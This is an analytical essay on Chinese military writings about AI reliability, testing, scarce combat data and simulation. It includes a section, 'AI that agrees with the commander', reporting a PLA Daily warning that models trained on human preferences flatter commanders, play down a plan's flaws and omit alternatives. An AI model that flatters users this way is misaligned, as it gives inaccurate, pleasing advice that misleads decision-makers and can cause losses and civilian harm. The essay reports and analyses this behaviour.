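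Most of that rise reflects more writing about AI. The explicit statements grew 3.4-fold, while articles linking AI with command roughly tripled. The statements amounted to about 5% of the AI coverage in 2018 and 6% in 2025. Enthusiasm for AI hasn't displaced the message, but the figures don't show that writers have become much more worried. Lim relied on keywords, so the counts measure how often a phrase or idea appears, not how seriously each author meant it.

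The writers give mostly military reasons. In Lim's collection, arguments about commanders and the battlefield outnumber those about Party control by more than 20 to one. The writers usually argue that a person, unlike an algorithm, can bear responsibility for a war. This may partly disguise a political concern, since Lim points out that professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the PLA. Even so, the writers chose military arguments to persuade officers.

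Similar essays continued to appear through late 2026. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) ("A look at the uncertainty of intelligentized command") appeared in *PLA Daily* on 5 November. It says AI widens perception, speeds up calculation and makes action more precise, but argues that uncertainty has moved into every link of the chain of command, where it is harder to see. On 3 December the paper published *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) ("How command competence can meet the challenge of algorithms"), which assigns calculation and pattern recognition to machines and leaves people to understand complicated situations, weigh values and take ultimate responsibility.

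Almost all of these writers propose the same safeguard, a human commander who makes the final decision. This is different from assurance, which requires evidence that the system works. A military that trusts its commanders to catch a system's mistakes may even be willing to field it with less of that evidence. The safeguard also depends on the commander having enough time and good enough information to notice a mistake, and a *PLA Daily* article from June 2026 gives a reason to doubt that the information will be good enough.

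### AI that agrees with the commander

The article, published on 9 June 2026, was about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. Liu reported the next day, in the *South China Morning Post* story *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, that the article called this a "severe threat" to a military that increasingly relies on automated systems. Models may agree with a user's blatant error rather than stick to the facts.

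The article blames how developers train models and the feedback that people give. Developers commonly ask people which of several answers from a model they prefer, then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. People like to hear that they are right. If this affects their ratings even slightly, training rewards agreement as well as accuracy, and the model may learn to agree with a user who is wrong.

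When a commander in a headquarters already favours a plan and asks an AI system to assess it, a sycophantic system may play down the plan's weaknesses and leave out the alternatives. The commander then feels surer of the plan, and that confidence shapes the next question. The *PLA Daily* article describes such "information cocoons" and warns that they could corrupt intelligence assessment, wargames and command decisions, leading to miscalculation, losses and collateral damage.

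Unlike the faults in the 2020–2022 survey, sycophancy can occur when no enemy has jammed the system or poisoned its data and nothing has malfunctioned. The system gives the kind of answer that its training rewarded. Sycophancy also undermines the safeguard that the other *PLA Daily* writers rely on, because the commander who makes the final decision is advised by a system that has learned to agree with the commander.

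An army that rewards loyalty may be especially vulnerable to AI models that flatter commanders. Because subordinates take a career risk when they contradict a superior, a model could be one of the few sources of disagreement without that risk, but not if it flatters the superior. The article, as Liu reports it, doesn't make this point about the PLA.

Western researchers had raised the same problem earlier. *Digital yes-men* (2025), from the Dutch Asser Institute, announced a study by its researcher Jonathan Kwik on military AI assistants that flatter their users. Kwik recommended better design and better user training. At the time, the Dutch army was developing its own language model, DefGPT, for wartime use. Specialists in several countries therefore share the Chinese concern, and the Chinese warning probably draws partly on foreign research.

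Chinese researchers were also discussing language models in command before 2026. A 2024 journal paper, *类ChatGPT赋能指挥控制的情报提升和情报局限* ("Intelligence gains and limits of ChatGPT-like systems in command and control"), traced how information would move through a command process that used such a model. It predicted large gains in intelligence work, but also possible "catastrophic consequences" from the model's limitations. *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024), from the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force, examined the technology's challenges as well as its uses, and listed "human in the loop" among its keywords.

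Other writers in *PLA Daily* are much more confident. On 24 November 2026, the Military Forum column printed *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, an essay by Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng on how AI changes the way armies understand war. Zhang and Meng want people to make qualitative judgments while machines handle the quantitative work. Algorithms would check the reliability of incoming information, remove the noise and give the commander a short, ranked product instead of raw data.

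Zhang and Meng describe this as a shift from what people can understand (看得懂) to what machines can calculate (算得出). An engineer worried about explainability could describe the problem in almost the same words. If an enemy tricks an algorithm into screening out a report, or the algorithm screens it out because it contradicts the commander's plan, the commander may never learn that the report existed. The essay appeared less than three weeks after the one on hidden uncertainty, so officers who read the newspaper regularly received both messages.

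Zhu and Cai (2026) take a middle position in *辩证看待精确指挥* ("A dialectical view of precise command"). They warn that an obsession with precision can cause misjudgment and rigid tactics, and that too much data can create a new kind of fog. They advise commanders to accept relative precision and practise deciding without complete information. This is good advice for a battle, where waiting can be fatal. Applying it to procurement would mean fielding weapons sooner and with less evidence that they are reliable, though Zhu and Cai don't suggest this.

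### Why an unreliable weapon is a military problem

Bresnick's findings support the argument that the PLA's desire to win gives it a reason to demand good evidence that a weapon works before relying on it. Chinese specialists know that a weapon that misses its target, hits a decoy or attacks its own side helps the enemy. This argument doesn't depend on Chinese goodwill or respect for international law.

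The survey also argues that soldiers who distrust a system will use it badly or not at all, in which case the PLA would have paid for a capability it doesn't have. Testing can help even when it finds no faults, because a crew that has seen a drone pass hard trials has a reason to trust it. Nouwens similarly reports that bias, poor reliability and untrustworthy data are obstacles to AI-enabled command in the PLA, whose own researchers consider it a distant prospect.

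This argument is a serious reply to NSCAI, and a stronger one than citing Chinese statements about ethics. But if it is right, some kinds of testing look much more worthwhile than others.

If an attack drone hits its target 60% of the time, three drones that fail independently have about a 94% chance of at least one hit. An army could rationally buy more drones instead of spending years making each one reliable, provided that the drones are cheap and their failures are harmless.

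The calculation changes if the enemy can deceive the drones. Suppose they work perfectly unless the enemy has a decoy that fools their software, and there is a 40% chance that it has one. Each drone still has a 60% chance of a hit, but all three run the same software and fail together. The chance of at least one hit therefore stays at 60%, even if the army sends 300, so the army can't make up for a poorly tested model by sending more drones.

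Self-interest should therefore make the PLA strictest about faults that an enemy can exploit across a whole fleet, and less strict about random failures in cheap weapons. Chinese authors write about altered inputs, contaminated data and camouflage, which fits this fairly well, although engineers anywhere would write about the same things.

Further trials also delay a weapon's use, so they are worthwhile only while the faults they are likely to find would do more harm than going without the weapon. An army that expects war soon may stop testing earlier than one with time to spare, even if both care equally about winning. China and the United States share an interest in weapons that work, but this doesn't show that Chinese standards will match American ones. It suggests only a minimum below which the PLA would be hurting itself.

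Finally, self-interest can only correct faults that people are able to report. *PLA Daily* writers openly discuss skewed training data, and some warn that it could make a model fire at secondary targets. They also write about fabricated data. By Lim's count, the term appeared in the paper six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. In new disciplinary rules at the end of 2025, the CMC warned units against false war-preparedness and fabricated training results. Yet in eight and a half years of articles, Lim found none that linked officers' fear of the purges to false reports, and those reports to the data that military AI would learn from.

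## The case that the writings say little about what China will field

The newspaper doesn't discuss fear and false reports, and it seems more likely that nobody there can print anything about the problem than that nobody has noticed it. Sceptics also doubt the warnings that do appear. If censors decide which worries get into print, and the people who know about the secret programmes have to keep quiet, the warnings may be a poor guide to the weapons China will field. Much of this case comes from Bresnick, who cautioned that it would be "unwise" to take the Chinese experts' arguments purely at face value.

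### What authors know and what they may print

People outside the PLA wrote most of the 59 articles in the survey. They probably had little access to sensitive technology, and insiders can't always publish what they know. Bresnick therefore makes no claim about the authors' influence and doesn't try to match their complaints to particular Chinese weapons. If an engineer writes that image-recognition networks are easy to deceive, readers can't tell whether the PLA's newest missile has this fault or its designers have found a fix that the engineer has never heard of.

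Poor access makes the writings less accurate, but it doesn't clearly bias them in one direction, because an outsider can miss a secret failure as easily as a secret breakthrough.

Censorship, including self-censorship, probably skews these writings. An author can safely write that neural networks everywhere are black boxes, but an account of how a named Chinese drone failed its trials would probably never be published. So the published record likely overrepresents general faults relative to specific Chinese ones. A complaint about the PLA's own practices is therefore more informative than one about AI in general, because its author risked more by making it.

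An accurate warning can affect what China fields only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Intelligence officers are often reluctant to give Xi unfiltered assessments, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy*. By contrast, Blasko, a retired US Army intelligence officer and former attaché in Beijing, writes in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019) that PLA units review their own mistakes after every major training event and pass the results up to the CMC. Both accounts could be right if officers find it easier to report that a battalion performed badly in training than that a favoured weapons programme doesn't work.

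### American weapons and weapons that don't exist

Some articles are mostly about other countries. Bresnick sorted the 59 articles into seven categories, one of which covers how foreign militaries, mainly the American one, have developed particular AI systems. Several authors also list publicly reported US tests to show that the United States is ahead.

This lets writers discuss AI weapons without revealing anything about Chinese ones, but readers can't tell whether a Chinese system has the same faults. Bresnick tried to record whether each concern was specific to China, which helps when the author made that clear.

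Discussions of American experience can still contain advice for the PLA. Some authors wrote that the US military had delayed expanding its unmanned forces while it worked on making the systems operate together. A Chinese planner could see this as a reason to wait or as a chance to get ahead.

Foreign readers have also mistaken proposals for working systems. In December 2023, researchers at a PLA university published a paper on using large language models to interpret a battlefield. Citing the paper, the *South China Morning Post* reported that a military laboratory had connected its own AI to commercial models, including Baidu's Ernie, and Baidu's shares fell 11.5% on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) went through the Chinese text and found that the researchers had only proposed a design for a military AI. Their experiments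 consisted of giving three prompts to commercial chatbots and recording the answers.

The Pentagon had made a worse mistake twenty years earlier. Its 2003 and 2004 reports to Congress cited a Hong Kong newspaper story about a Chinese "parasitic" satellite that could attach to another satellite and disrupt or destroy it, though the Pentagon said it couldn't confirm the claim. *A Military Intelligence Failure?* (Kulacki and Wright, 2004) traced the story to a self-described military enthusiast in a small town in Anhui province, who ran an online bulletin board full of posts about fanciful secret weapons.

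Kulacki and Wright thought that technical journals wouldn't reveal secret programmes but would show which technologies Chinese specialists were developing and discussing. When they searched a database of more than ten million Chinese articles, they found a single speculative sentence about a parasite satellite. That should have made the Pentagon more suspicious of reports about such a satellite, even though a well-kept secret would also leave few traces.

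Foreign readers are less likely to imagine a weapon that doesn't exist when Chinese writers complain about AI than when they boast about it. But readers may still credit the PLA with a safeguard it lacks if they mistake a testing standard that an engineer has proposed for one the PLA already follows.

### Are the warnings meant for foreigners?

China might publish doubts to look responsible, or to persuade rivals that its weapons are worse than they are. PLA strategists have written that deterrence sometimes works better "when different things are said by different people", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Science of Military Strategy (2013)*. But deterrence usually requires looking strong, so this idea is a better explanation for boasts about missiles than for published doubts about them.

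Bresnick replies that journal authors write for other Chinese specialists. An author who invented a weakness to fool foreigners would mislead the colleagues who design and buy China's weapons, and few of those foreigners would ever see the article. When Beijing wants to warn an adversary, it uses a fairly recognizable series of threats, which does not include articles about sensors in engineering journals. Godwin and Miller describe the threats as meant first to deter and then, if deterrence fails, to justify the use of force.

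Blasko makes a similar argument about the PLA's older criticisms of its commanders. Soldiers study articles containing these criticisms in mandatory political sessions, and Blasko sees the custom as a way for the PLA to "know itself" rather than to hide its growing strength. General slogans about the PLA's weaknesses, such as the "five incapables", don't appear in the defence white papers that China writes for foreigners. Blasko also told a US congressional commission that English-language publications from China rarely contain bad news. A government that wanted foreigners to think its army was weak would presumably include such criticism in what it wrote for them.

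In *Chinese Military Strategy*, Kulacki (2017) reports that some contributors to the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* told him they hadn't considered its effect on outside audiences, because they were writing for China's defence establishment and political leaders. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since people trying to deceive foreigners would say the same. Without relying on such testimony, Mattis argues in *Observations on PLA Studies* that a military that wants fast, closely coordinated operations needs a professional conversation about equipment and tactics, and can only have it in open publications.

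Most of the journal articles are therefore unlikely to be deliberate messaging. That explanation is much more plausible for statements at press conferences and international forums, where Chinese officials know that foreigners are listening.

### Warnings that ask for more AI

A better argument for the sceptics' view is that many of the experts in Bresnick's survey described a fault in order to propose a technology that would fix it.

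In one article, the vice chairman of a Chinese sensor-industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones in quality, then called for an industrial policy to fund companies that develop sensor materials. The criticism may be accurate, but it is also an argument for funding. If it succeeds, China would spend more on sensors and perhaps get better ones, without changing how long the PLA tests them.

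Other authors proposed using huge numbers of sensors to make up for their poor quality. This may be sound engineering, since a second sensor can catch what the first one misses. But it shows that an author can admit a component is unreliable and still recommend buying it in bulk. Anyone who uses the warnings to predict that China will be cautious has to check whether the author proposes waiting, and few seem to do so.

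### How much should the warnings change a forecast?

A simple probability calculation shows how far these objections reduce the value of the warnings. All of its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a reader begins with a 60% belief that China fields AI weapons with lighter assurance than the United States does. Chinese specialists would probably publish warnings whether or not this is true, because engineers in careful armies worry about faults and engineers in careless armies have more faults to worry about. Let's say the warnings are 80% likely if assurance is lighter, and 95% likely if it isn't, because a careful PLA would be somewhat more willing to print them. Bayes' rule then gives the reader's new belief:

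(0.60 × 0.80) / (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.95) = 0.48 / 0.86 ≈ 56%

So the warnings lower the figure by only four percentage points. With the same numbers, finding no warnings would have raised the reader's belief much more, from 60% to about 86%.

The result depends mostly on how likely a careless PLA would be to let the warnings appear. Someone who thinks it would usually suppress them might replace the 80% with 30%, and the reader's belief that the PLA is careless would then fall to about 32%. Blasko's evidence supports a high number, because the PLA has long printed criticism of its own faults while those faults persist.

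A tenth article's warning adds very little to the first nine, because the ten authors probably read the same foreign research and write under the same censorship. Repeating the first calculation for each of the ten articles would give about 21%, but that treats each article as independent evidence.

Regulations and budgets could matter much more than articles, because they show that somebody with authority has committed the PLA to doing something. Suppose the reader learned that a PLA regulation required AI-guided missiles to pass trials against decoys, and that a budget funded those trials. If finding both were 20% likely under lighter assurance and 70% likely otherwise, the reader's belief in lighter assurance would fall from 60% to 30%.

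### When earlier writings came before practice

A published doubt would also be a better predictor if its author controlled the requirements a weapon must meet before the PLA accepts it, but outsiders rarely know whether an author has this power. An analyst at the US National Defense University writes in The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* that well-informed Chinese experts can be hard to distinguish from merely prolific ones. The analyst recommends checking what China says against what it builds and does, and finds non-official writings most useful when the Party hasn't decided a question or is reconsidering it.

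A statement from a senior leader doesn't guarantee what China will do either. Xi pledged in 2015 that China would not militarize the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but satellite images soon showed that it was doing so.

The PLA's earlier writings on missiles and nuclear weapons allow a rough test of how well publications predict practice. In the early 1990s, Chinese strategists were developing "limited deterrence", which called for enough accurate nuclear weapons to fight a limited nuclear war at every level of escalation. Johnston (1995/96), in *China’s New “Old Thinking”*, wrote that the "straight-line prediction" from this would be a visible shift in China's forces over the next decade or so, although budgets and arms control might hold it back.

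*China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros, 2010) found that the PLA had discussed limited deterrence but that China had rejected it. Senior civilian leaders and top nuclear scientists dominated nuclear strategy, and they continued to favour a small force that could survive an attack and retaliate. The PLA received much more money from the mid-1990s on, but spent it on conventional forces. Many strategists had written in favour of limited deterrence, but they didn't set the requirements for the nuclear force.

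Johnston's prediction may still prove early rather than wrong. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the Pentagon repeated its allegation that China is seeking low-yield warheads to strike military targets and control escalation. But a forecast that takes thirty years to come true is of little use for five-year planning.

PLA writings were a better guide to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* stated that China "can" do this. Kulacki (2015), in *China's Nuclear Forces Feeling U.S. Pressure*, reported that Chinese military planners intended to build early-warning systems that would make it possible. At the time, China stored its warheads separately from its missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's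 Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert* (2015).

The strategists who wrote the book later told Kulacki that "can" meant such a launch wouldn't violate China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They did not mean that China had the technology or had decided to adopt the practice. The 2013 sentence therefore showed that strategists were keeping an option open, but it did not describe China's forces.

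China has since moved towards that option. A former Chinese officer wrote that the country could detect incoming missiles and retaliate before they landed (Kyodo News, *China can launch nuclear counterattacks within minutes*, 2020). According to the Pentagon's December 2025 report, summarized in Erickson (2025), China can detect a long-range missile launch within 90 seconds and has more than 100 loaded silos. China's November 2025 white paper mentions improvements in early warning and rapid response but, as Liang notes, does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. The writing preceded the practice by about a decade, but that doesn't show that the authors persuaded anyone, since they may have known what the leadership was already considering.

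The anti-ship ballistic missile is the clearest success in predicting Chinese weapons from Chinese journals. In *On the Verge of a Game-Changer* (2009), Erickson and Yang noticed that Chinese discussion of hitting ships with land-based missiles had become more widespread, technical and focused on operations, and suggested that China might be closer than ever to having such a weapon. They cautioned in *Using the Land to Control the Sea?* (2009) that the open literature proved deep interest in the missile but not its existence.

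By December 2010, the American commander in the Pacific had judged that the DF-21D missile had reached roughly what the US military calls initial operational capability. In *China Deploys World’s First Long-Range, Land-Based ‘Carrier Killer’*, Erickson and Collins wrote that it had reached this stage far faster than many foreign observers had thought possible.

Readers could learn about the weapon from the journals, but not how much testing the PLA would require. The head of US Navy intelligence said that China had tested the missile over land but that the United States had not observed a test over water, according to press reports that the blog World Best Militaries (2011) reposted. This could mean the PLA fielded an anti-ship missile before trying it at sea, or that it considered the missile unfinished. Erickson (2012) favoured something like the second explanation, and thought the PLA's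 definition of "operational" was probably stricter than the American one, at least in some respects. If so, an American who compared when the two countries "fielded" a weapon could wrongly conclude that China had tested less.

These cases are about weapons and postures that Chinese authors wanted. The PLA's criticism of its own commanders is a closer parallel to the warnings about AI, and it did lead to action. By early 2019 the main slogans of this criticism had appeared in more than 500 *PLA Daily* articles, according to Blasko. The PLA designed 17 large exercises in 2016 to address the "five incapables", and cited the "two inabilities" as a reason for more realistic training when it issued new training rules in 2018. Successive CMC chairmen had endorsed such criticisms, so the critics had an authority that most authors on AI lack.

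The PLA publicly admitted these problems and trained harder to fix them, but it kept issuing new equipment in the meantime. A researcher at a PLA academy complained that the military had deployed many advanced weapons without enough soldiers who could use them. In 2018, a battalion with China's newest Type 99A tanks lost an exercise, and its commander explained that the unit had studied the older tanks and did not yet completely understand the new ones.

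Blasko and Gunnell, in *Assessing the PLA's Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC's Goals*, advise comparing what the PLA says about itself with what it does and the options it passes up. China has passed up at least one weapon it knew how to build. It said in 1999 that it had developed a neutron bomb by the mid-1980s but had not deployed it. Fravel and Medeiros suggest that leaders may have worried about giving field commanders the authority to use it, but the reason is still unclear. If the PLA holds back an AI weapon because it fears losing control of it, foreigners may not find out for years, whatever its engineers have published.

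## Scarce combat data and the gap between simulation and war

The complaints about data are among the more informative in Bresnick's survey because many concern the PLA's own records and exercises rather than AI in general. The underlying problem is that China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which judged that China fought relatively poorly even then and that PLA training still lacks the "smell of gunpowder".

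A target-recognition model tends to work well on new cases that resemble its labelled training examples, but much less reliably on others. In peacetime, the PLA can photograph an American destroyer from many angles and record its radar signals. It has far fewer chances to record the same ship after the crew has switched off the radar, launched decoys and begun jamming, because navies save their best countermeasures for war.

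### Paper records and mild exercises

Part of the shortage comes from how the military keeps records. In a Dalian Naval Academy paper on using AI in live firing of naval guns, Qian Guixin and Sheng Da (2020) explain that the military writes some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. In Bresnick's summary, this introduces errors and keeps other units from using the data to train their own systems. A gunnery log could be good training material, since it would normally connect the range, the wind and the ship's movement to where the shells landed, but it has to be digitized before a model can learn from it.

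Authors in the survey write that the PLA also has trouble sharing digital data between services, branches and weapon systems. Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang (2021) add that it keeps poor track of the data it owns, so other military organizations and defence suppliers often don't know what exists. A navy engineer who needs radar recordings of a certain aircraft, for example, may never find out that the air force has them.

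The Chinese navy has started to work on the shortage of data. Wong's *Chinese military unveils new data unit to help naval commanders make decisions* describes a team that quickly analysed thousands of data points from a recent exercise and gave the ships a report. Such teams will make exercise data easier to use, but they won't supply data from combat.

According to Bresnick, *Research on the Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Military Field* (Li Bo-xia, Hang Feng, Li Qi-feng and Zheng Ming-xin, 2022) expresses concern that China lacks the combat data it needs to train intelligent weapons. Exercises are smaller and less intense than combat, so a system trained on them may behave differently in a war. Simulations could fill some of the gap, but they take a lot of time and money.

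Li Bo-xia and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a war would solve the problem quickly. Battles are confusing and enemies deceive, which makes it hard to label the data credibly. The organizers of an exercise know what every blip on the radar was, but in a battle a pilot may report sinking a destroyer that was really a decoy, and a model trained on that report would learn to classify decoys as destroyers. Labeling the data from a strike requires a reliable assessment of it, and the PLA may be especially weak at this. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, the CSIS study that Ma reported on, think the PLA could have serious trouble identifying, engaging and assessing targets that it hasn't planned for.

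Leng Xinyu (2022), another author in Bresnick's survey, notes that military AI systems generate much less data than civilian ones. A carmaker can collect recordings from its customers every day, but an anti-ship missile uses its seeker only once, for a few minutes. Zhang Guyue (2021), also in the survey, doubts whether data can ever give an AI weapon combat experience. That doubt seems about right for systems that advise commanders, but it is probably too pessimistic for narrow tasks, since recognizing a ship's hull doesn't require understanding the battle.

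The PLA also can't fully trust the records it has. Jones and colleagues write that the effects of corruption include falsified training certificates, evaluation reports and proficiency reports, as well as fabricated maintenance books.

False reports do more harm than random mistakes because officers nearly always falsify results to make them look better, whereas random mistakes partly cancel out as the data grows. If missile crews hit 60% of their targets in exercises but report 90%, a planning model trained on their reports would assign one missile to a target for a 90% chance of a hit, when three are needed. Collecting more reports from the same crews would not correct the error.

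### A detector in unfamiliar waters

A simple example shows how much a model can lose when conditions change. Suppose a coastal surveillance system has to classify 1,000 objects in the Taiwan Strait. Twenty are enemy warships, and the other 980 are fishing boats, ferries, cargo ships and decoys. In conditions like those in its training data, the system detects 95% of the warships and raises a false alarm on 2% of everything else. In unfamiliar conditions, with jamming and new decoys, it detects 70% and raises a false alarm on 6%. (The rates are illustrative.)

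| Conditions | Warships detected | Warships missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 19 | 1 | 19.6 | 49% |
| Unfamiliar | 14 | 6 | 58.8 | 19% |

Even in familiar conditions, only about half of the alarms are correct, because the false alarms (2% of 980 objects) are about as numerous as the correct ones (95% of 20). In unfamiliar conditions, only about a fifth are correct, mostly because the false alarm rate rises. If the detection rate fell to 70% and the false alarm rate stayed at 2%, about 42% of the alarms would still be correct.

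Suppose the commander has 40 missiles, each of which hits whatever it is fired at. In familiar conditions, the commander can fire at every alarm and hit 19 warships. In unfamiliar conditions, there are about 73 alarms. If they all look alike and the commander picks 40 at random, the missiles will hit, on average, about eight warships and 32 other objects, some of them probably ferries.

The share of correct alarms also depends on how common warships are. If only five of the 1,000 objects were warships, a detector that performed as well as it did in familiar conditions would again be right in only about a fifth of its alarms. The PLA would therefore have to know what traffic to expect in the strait during a war. Peacetime recordings are a poor guide to this, because merchant captains may flee and the enemy may hide among the ships that stay.

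Engineers can make the detector stricter, so it raises fewer false alarms but misses more warships. But to choose the right setting, they need to know both error rates in wartime conditions, and they lack the data to measure them.

### Making data without a war

Some authors in Bresnick's survey want to simulate data from several kinds of sensor, or to enlarge small datasets by altering the samples. An engineer can turn one picture of a ship into hundreds by rotating it, blurring it and adding fog. This helps with angles and weather, whose effects engineers understand well. It can't supply a decoy that nobody on the Chinese side has thought of, and if the engineer's computer model of the ship is wrong, all the synthetic pictures will share the mistake.

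*Think of Several Issues on Precision Guided Weapons Intelligentizing* (Fan and Zhang, 2024) lists building large samples and turning simulated performance into real capability among the problems facing intelligent missiles. Both authors have ties to China's air-to-air missile institute in Luoyang. One of their remedies is hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which engineers connect real equipment, such as a missile's seeker, to a computer that simulates everything else. This can expose faults in the seeker's electronics that a purely digital simulation would miss. But the seeker still reacts to an artificial target, so the test is limited by what the engineers know about the real one.

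Fan and Zhang also recommend transfer learning, which several authors in Bresnick's survey favour too. Transfer learning trains a model on a task with plenty of data and then adapts it to a similar task with little. Luo, He and Kang (2024) applied it to missile guidance in *A Multitask Guidance Algorithm Based on Transfer Learning*. A neural network can learn to turn a missile's flight state into steering commands, but the right commands change with the task, and retraining the network each time takes a lot of trajectory data.

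Luo and colleagues used one task with many labelled examples and two with very few. One part of their network extracts features from the flight data, and a second part predicts which task the features came from. Training adjusts the first part to make those predictions fail. The remaining features should be those the tasks share, and separate predictors turn them into commands for each task.

The method worked in numerical simulations, so the data for the new tasks also came from equations. Transfer learning depends on the old and new tasks being similar. Guidance is a promising use because flight mechanics are the same in peace and war. Target recognition is harder because the enemy will deliberately make its warships look different from the ships in the training data.

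Small-sample methods are designed to learn more from each example. One that writers Bresnick cites mention is Bayesian program learning, which treats an example as the output of a short program that combines simple parts. A system that has learned how parts usually combine can recognize a new category after seeing it once or a few times. The method is best known for recognizing handwritten characters, whose parts are pen strokes. A radar echo under jamming is harder to divide into parts. Even a method that needs three pictures instead of 3,000 needs pictures that reflect combat conditions, so training it on peacetime pictures will leave much the same gap.

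Other authors suggest making up for missing data with human knowledge, stored in knowledge graphs. These are machine-readable networks of facts, such as which radar belongs to which class of ship. The approach is sensible for facts that specialists know, but less useful for judging what matters in a battle, because the PLA has few people left who have fought one. Lim describes CMC vice chairman Zhang Youxia and Joint Staff Department chief Liu Zhenli, who were purged at the same time, as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience.

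Researchers can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a powerful one so that it can run on modest hardware. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that researchers linked to the PLA use the technique widely (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video after losing communications. A team at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

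Distillation produces a smaller model that needs less computing power, but that model usually inherits the large model's gaps along with its knowledge. If the large model was trained without data from a naval war, distillation can't supply it.

Qian and Sheng made the more practical suggestion of working with commercial firms that specialize in processing data. Such firms could probably help the navy digitize and clean its gunnery records, but they are less likely to have data that the navy can use. CSET assessed the two countries' data resources and concluded that military AI needs data from the particular environment in which it will operate, and that commercial data and models rarely transfer.

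### Wargames and virtual battlefields

Wargames can produce almost unlimited data. *Learning Without Fighting*, Kania's 2019 article in China Brief, described how the PLA was using AI in wargames to make up for its lack of combat experience and to generate data for training further AI. One inspiration was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the world's best Go players. In September 2017 a Chinese program called Prophet 1.0 beat human teams seven to one in a wargame. In April 2018 another program, Xiao Yi, beat players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University six to two.

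AlphaGo could learn by playing against itself because Go has the same rules in training as in a match. A wargame's rules, however, reflect its designers' beliefs about war. Suppose the designers let a missile launcher reload in ten minutes when it really takes an hour. After a million games, a program will probably find that plans with rapid second salvos win, and it will recommend them. The better the program is at winning the game, the more thoroughly it will exploit such mistakes. A human player who has served with a launcher might avoid those plans even though they win in the game.

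Kania also expected the move from games to the battlefield to be hard, and asked whether the PLA might overestimate how far lessons from games apply to real war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute later similarly criticized China's AI simulations for lacking the unpredictability and chaos of combat.

Chinese researchers have tried to make the games more realistic. According to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*, one team limited how much knowledge a virtual commander can store, so it has to delete some when its memory is full. This makes the commander more like a person without making the simulated battle more realistic.

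The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* describes an AI system for frontline decisions that was tested in simulated amphibious assaults. The system reportedly decided 43% faster than experienced commanders and picked out relevant information with over 90% accuracy. The speed might carry over to a real landing, since it depends mostly on computing, but there is much less reason to expect the accuracy to carry over.

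Li Bo-xia and colleagues recommend parallel systems, a more ambitious kind of simulation. A parallel system runs an artificial version of an environment alongside the real one and uses it to tune algorithms for new situations. Xiong and Li (2025) propose a closely related approach in *Digital twin battlefield*. They complain that current combat simulations are slow to reflect the situation and have physical models that nobody can update. Their digital twin would take in data from many sources and keep correcting its models during the battle.

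A twin of this kind would have much better data on Chinese forces than on the enemy. Chinese units can report their own position, fuel and ammunition, but estimates of the enemy's would depend on sensors that the enemy is trying to deceive. In peacetime, the twin can only mirror exercises.

The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, already trains with a virtual battlefield. Zhang, Li and Mao (2026) visited one of its brigades for *PLA Daily* in October 2026 and described its system in *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* ("With AI boosting combat power, the 'virtual battlefield' gets closer to real combat"). Soldiers had often felt that the brigade's earlier simulated training was like a video game. Live exercises against an opposing force were slow and expensive because the brigade had to move troops, prepare sites and post guards. The upgraded system maps real troops and equipment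 into a digital space, where they face an AI-controlled opponent.

In the exercise that Zhang and colleagues watched, an unidentified aircraft approached the brigade's position at an altitude of 1,000 metres, and the commander ordered jamming. The exercise staff then announced that the target, a drone, could resist the jamming, and the crew had to aim a weapon as it closed from five kilometres to one. The system also scores each team from recorded data, whereas the brigade used to rely partly on impressions.

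This is probably better training than the brigade had before, and the recorded data could be useful. But someone on the Chinese side had decided that the drone would resist jamming, and an American drone might fail to respond for a reason nobody in the brigade had imagined. Zhang and colleagues give no figures on how closely results in the virtual battlefield match those of live firings. An engineer would need that comparison before training a weapon on the data.

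### Waiting for data that won't come

The PLA can collect more exercise records and sensor recordings every year, so when these are scarce, it makes sense for a cautious military to wait for more. But if China stays at peace, it will have no more combat data in 2036 than it has now, so waiting until that data is good enough could mean never fielding an AI system.

In Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), Bresnick explains that the PLA's leaders value AI decision-making particularly because most of their people lack battlefield experience. The long peace behind that inexperience also makes the PLA's AI harder to train. Commanders who have never fought are also poorly equipped to notice when the AI's advice is wrong.

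In *China’s Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul found that the PLA was seeking to buy decision aids, sensor tools and data-fusion algorithms in 2023 and 2024. This suggests that the shortage of combat data hasn't held back demand, but it doesn't prove that the PLA fields systems with unknown error rates.

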